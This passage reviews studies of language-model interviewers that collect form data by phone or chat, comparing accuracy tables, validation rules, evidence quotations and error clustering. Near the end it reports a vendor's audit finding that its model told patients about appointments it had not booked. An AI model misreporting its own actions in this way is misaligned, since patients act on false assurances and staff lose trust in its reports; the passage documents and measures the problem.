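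3. If the attempts run out, the code skips the field or ends the call. It skips the caller's name, but ends the call if it can't establish her district or whether she is pregnant.
4. If the value passes, the code records it and moves on to the next question that applies.

Saying "I don't know" to an optional question doesn't use up an attempt. The design goes further than Dokme and Heck's controller, which corrects a model's searches but keeps no complete record of its own.

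The second model still decides when to end a completed call, although the code tells it which questions remain. A clinic would be safer if the code decided that too, since the interviewer model in the clinic call hung up without asking about allergies.

### Testing FormBharo on recorded calls

Dalmia and colleagues tested FormBharo on 960 simulated calls in Hindi. They invented five callers and scripted 48 routes through the 12-field form for each. The form branches, so a single call includes only 8 to 11 of the questions. Five women recorded every answer four times: in good conditions, with background noise, at a different distance from the microphone, and at an unusually fast or slow pace.

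The researchers then compared 11 models on clean transcripts and on transcripts from three speech-to-text systems. The table shows seven of the models and two of the systems. "Turns" is the share of answers that the model processed without error, and "fields" is the share of form fields with the right value at the end of the call.

| Model | Turns, clean transcripts | Fields, clean transcripts | Fields, Scribe v2 | Fields, Nova-3 |
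|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.79% | 99.95% | 89.37% | 84.73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.36% | 100% | 92.50% | 87.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.15% | 99.66% | 93.01% | 84.54% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.72% | 99.56% | 58.66% | 86.09% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.96% | 100% | 89.48% | 83.92% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 89.36% | 92.83% | 91.84% | 83.37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.11% | 95.99% | 91.50% | 86.33% |

Dalmia and colleagues use "form completion" to mean the field score. They don't report the share of calls that ended with a perfect form, which the name could suggest.

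GPT-5.5 processed 99.8% of turns correctly on clean transcripts, more than any other model. But with Scribe v2, it got fewer fields right than Mistral Medium 3.5, which had the lowest field score of all 11 models on clean transcripts. GLM-5.1 had the largest drop, about 41 points with Scribe v2, but this is an outlier. It lost only 9 to 13 points with the other two systems, and no other model lost more than about 16 points with any system. The median loss was between 7 and 14 points, depending on the system.

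The turn score fell much less on real speech, by a median of 0.4 to 3.1 points. Dalmia and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate during a call, but their counting method probably contributes, because they removed duplicate tests from the turn score. A caller gives her name at the start of all 48 of her calls, so that answer counts once per recording condition, but her last answer follows a different conversation each time, so it counts 48 times.

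Counting the routes through the form this way gives 1,880 tests, which matches the paper's total. About half of them concern the last question, which asks for four digits of a national identity number, and only 3% concern the caller's name, district and clinic. In whole calls, those three fields make up nearly a third of the questions, and the researchers deliberately chose names that are hard to transcribe. A developer who looked only at the turn score would underestimate how much mishearing damages the form.

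### What the rules catch

On clean transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 4% of turns, but every field ended up correct. Each error was a number returned as text, such as "5" in quotation marks, which the code converted. The paper identifies no other kind of recovered error. The conversion lets a cheaper model match the best ones, but it only fixes the format of values the model had already extracted correctly.

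Asking again should correct other errors, such as a phone number with a missing digit. The tests can't measure this, because a recorded caller can't answer a repeated question.

No format rule can catch a wrong value that is well formed. In the clinic call, simple rules would have mixed success:

| Possible error | Would a simple rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| The model never asks about allergies | Yes, if the code keeps the call open while the field is empty |
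| "Six" months becomes "sixteen" | Yes, because no pregnancy lasts that long |
| The phone number loses a digit | Yes |
| One digit of the phone number is wrong | No |
| The record says five months instead of six | No, because both are possible |
| The record says "none" under medicines | No, because it is a permitted answer |

Rules between fields wouldn't catch the wrong digit either, because nothing else in the clinic's form depends on the phone number.

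Reading values back to the caller would catch some of these errors, but FormBharo loses marks in the tests for doing this, presumably because it makes calls longer. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale use would need some way to confirm or correct values. They also note that their scripts contain no wrong, partial or self-corrected answers, so the results don't show how FormBharo would handle a caller who changes an answer from five months to six.

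### From correct fields to correct forms

A high field score can hide a large number of faulty forms. If each of $n$ fields is right with probability $a$, and errors in different fields are independent, the probability that the whole form is right is $a^n$. For 12 fields at 99%,

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89,$$

so about one form in nine contains an error.

Errors that cluster in the same forms leave more of the other forms perfect, and errors that spread out leave fewer. Without knowing how the errors are distributed, one can only say that the share of perfect forms lies between $1 - n(1-a)$, or zero if that is negative, and $a$. For 12 fields:

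| Average field accuracy | Perfect forms if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 88–99% |
| 92% | 37% | 4–92% |
| 85% | 14% | 0–85% |

FormBharo's models typically got about 92% of fields right with Scribe v2, so its share of perfect forms could be almost anything.

Errors within a call are unlikely to be independent. Each test call has one voice and one recording condition, so a noisy line affects every answer. If the pregnancy field is wrong, the caller also gets the wrong questions. A pregnant caller may be asked for the name of a child she doesn't have, and if she can't answer, the code ends the call and leaves every later field empty.

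In the tests, the recorded caller continues with the correct script whatever the model extracts. The scores therefore leave out most of the damage that taking a wrong branch or ending early would do in a real call.

### Requiring the respondent's own words

Code can also check whether a value has an evidence span. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, applied this check to case reports on sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. A model processed 24,588 abstracts, with 53 fields to consider for each. It could leave a field unanswered or enter a value with a supporting quotation, and code searched the abstract for the quotation, ignoring capitals and spacing. If the quotation wasn't there, the code returned the error to the model, which had up to three attempts. If they all failed, the code left the field out and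 logged the failure separately from "unknown".

Only 0.5% of the fields permanently failed this check or one of the others, and in 61% of those failures the quotation did not occur in the abstract. But 20.8% of the abstracts had at least one failed field. This is close to the 22.6% that the formula for independent errors predicts, so the failures were spread out almost as if they were independent. One likely reason is that the model handled each field in a separate request, whereas fields in a phone call share a line, a speaker and a history.

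Medical reviewers then checked the answers for 100 abstracts. Of 1,116 values, 94.9% matched the reviewers' own. The model entered 56 wrong values, all of which passed the quotation check. For 34 of them, the reviewers thought the field should have been empty. The model did worst on questions such as where the first tumour was, which it got right in 27 of 39 cases. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a genuine quotation can describe a different tumour, or a period that began at a different point. They didn't check the empty fields for missed values, so the omission rate is unknown.

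Other studies have found the same gap between a real quotation and a correct value:

- In Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, a quotation that really did state a limit of 65 g accompanied a value in the wrong field.
- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had models answer clinical questions with quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. A form field usually claims less than a sentence of medical advice, so the gap may be smaller for records.
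- *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) found that 90% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals occurred in the source text, but warns that this doesn't prove they support the values.

A missing quotation doesn't prove that a value is wrong, either. In the study of plants and animals, over a third of the failed checks came from one field whose evidence was in a part of the database that the check didn't search. When Wu and colleagues made their quotation checks stricter, the checks blanked 61 fields, 53 of which had been correct.

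Interviews make the check harder because people give short answers. In the clinic call, the only evidence for "pregnant" may be the word "yes", which could support almost any claim. This is another reason to store the question with each answer, which would also let staff see when a "yes" or "no" answered a leading question.

*Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer that keeps this kind of trail. The interviewer asked 246 people about their use of AI at work. After each answer, a small language model rated the person's expertise and noted the evidence for the rating. The rating then determined how demanding the next question was. The software stored answers, ratings and questions together, so a researcher could trace why a participant got a particular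 question.

The ratings matched people's own assessments in 78.9% of cases. But the evidence supported a rating rather than a field value, and the researchers did not measure how often the evidence was accurate.

The same interviewer uses the model to compare each new question with earlier ones before asking it, and to reject it if it covers much the same information. This check rejected 6% of questions on the first try. It saves people from repeating themselves, but in a clinic it could block the question that would resolve the conflict about the caller's medicines. Code that tracks disputed fields could exempt questions about those fields.

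### Letting the model run the whole form

The obvious alternative is to give a model the form and let it conduct the interview by itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, tried this with three models and three forms for following up cancer patients. Another model played the patients. All three interviewers handled a form with ten multiple-choice questions well, but they ran into trouble with longer ones:

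| Error | 45 questions: Qwen-Plus | 45 questions: DeepSeek | 45 questions: GPT-4.1 | 53 questions with branches: Qwen-Plus | 53 questions with branches: DeepSeek | 53 questions with branches: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a question | 19 | 16 | 29 | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Skipped a question | 6 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Took a wrong branch | – | – | – | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ended too early | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 5 |

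GPT-4.1 never finished the 45-question form within the limit of 80 turns. One interview in the study went on for 3,133 turns.

Liu and colleagues also built a version in which code chose the questions, repeated unanswered ones and followed the branches. It needed 47% fewer turns on average, and its extraction stayed accurate on the longer forms. Part of this improvement came from combining related questions into one and giving the model worked examples for interpreting answers. The researchers also didn't publish a matching count of the new version's errors. The comparison is still good evidence that a model can lose its place in a long form, and code that keeps a list of unanswered questions prevents that directly. A current model might manage the clinic's five fields without such code.

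### When the answer is too vague

Code can guarantee that every question is asked, but it can't check whether the answer is good enough. In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) studied answer quality with 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. Before seeing a doctor, each patient answered 15 standard questions by text from either a fixed questionnaire, GPT-4 or a medically trained person posing as a chatbot. The researchers counted an answer as satisfactory if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant.

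| Interviewer | Satisfactory answers, including follow-ups | Poor answers followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 79.7% | none |
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 8 of 37 |
| Person | 92.1% | 22 of 41 |

Only the difference between the questionnaire and the person was statistically significant. Follow-up questions usually worked, but GPT-4 asked them after only 1 of 20 unclear answers, although it had been instructed to follow up on vague answers. The people followed up on 9 of 15. When one patient answered a question about medicines with "yes - the pill", the person asked whether this meant a contraceptive. GPT-4 did not follow up when a patient answered "Yes" to a question about a personal or family history of mental illness.

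The questionnaire did as well as the others on simple questions. All the patients who filled it out gave satisfactory answers about allergies. The study measured how usable the answers were, not whether they were true. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

A developer can combine the two approaches by having the model mark an answer as unclear and having code insist on a follow-up. Aluffi, Zietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic benchmarking framework for LLM-based conversational data capture*, tested something close to this, though they put the rule in the model's instructions. GPT-4o collected 20 fields for a loan application from simulated applicants, also played by GPT-4o. Some gave clear answers and others gave vague ones, such as a loan "comparable to a small car's cost". Each figure is the share of 20 runs in which every field was right:

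| Applicant | No follow-up questions | Follow-up questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 100% |
| Vague | 0% | 60% |

Despite the 0%, the model without follow-ups marked 55% of the vague applicants' fields as unclear instead of guessing, and it got every name right. But it never got the loan amount, and a lender can't do much with the form without that.

The runs with clear applicants also show clustered errors. Several fields, including the postcode, were right in only 80% of the runs without follow-ups. Since 80% of those runs were entirely correct, these fields must all have failed in the same four runs.

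Aluffi and colleagues work for the company sea.dev. They instructed their simulated applicants to give a clear answer when asked for one. Real applicants may not know the answer, so follow-up questions would probably help them less.

### A vendor's account of live calls

The best published results from live calls come from Hippocratic AI, reporting on its own product. In the two-stage system that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, one component works out during the call which question the patient is answering and proposes a value. The system repeats important values, such as names, phone numbers and medicines, back to the patient and stores them only if the patient confirms them. This could catch a wrong digit that FormBharo's rules would accept, if the patient is paying attention.

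After the call, another component reads the full transcript and extracts the values again. A final step compares the two sets and either chooses a value for each field or marks the field as unresolved. This can recover an answer the patient gave before or long after the question, such as the caller's mention of her tablets, but by then nobody can ask her about it without calling her back.

The company also checks what the model tells patients. In audits, it found that in 0.49% of scheduling calls, the model told patients about appointments it hadn't booked. With a check against the booking system during the call, the figure fell to 0.13%.

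According to the report, forms had an error rate of 64.6% with GPT-4o, 15.0% with the company's main model alone and 0.5% with the full system. If these figures are comparable, the surrounding checks removed most of the errors the company's model made. But the company chose the comparison, and GPT-4o was already old when the report appeared. Reviewers also rechecked values the system had already entered, so they could overlook a plausible mistake more easily than if they had filled in the forms themselves.

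The company's audits, which counted errors per field and per call, suggest that errors in live calls also tend to occur together in the same call. The report doesn't give the average form length, but if it was ten fields, a call with any error had about two wrong fields in the first audit period and about four in the second. A clinic that finds one wrong value should therefore check the rest of that caller's record.
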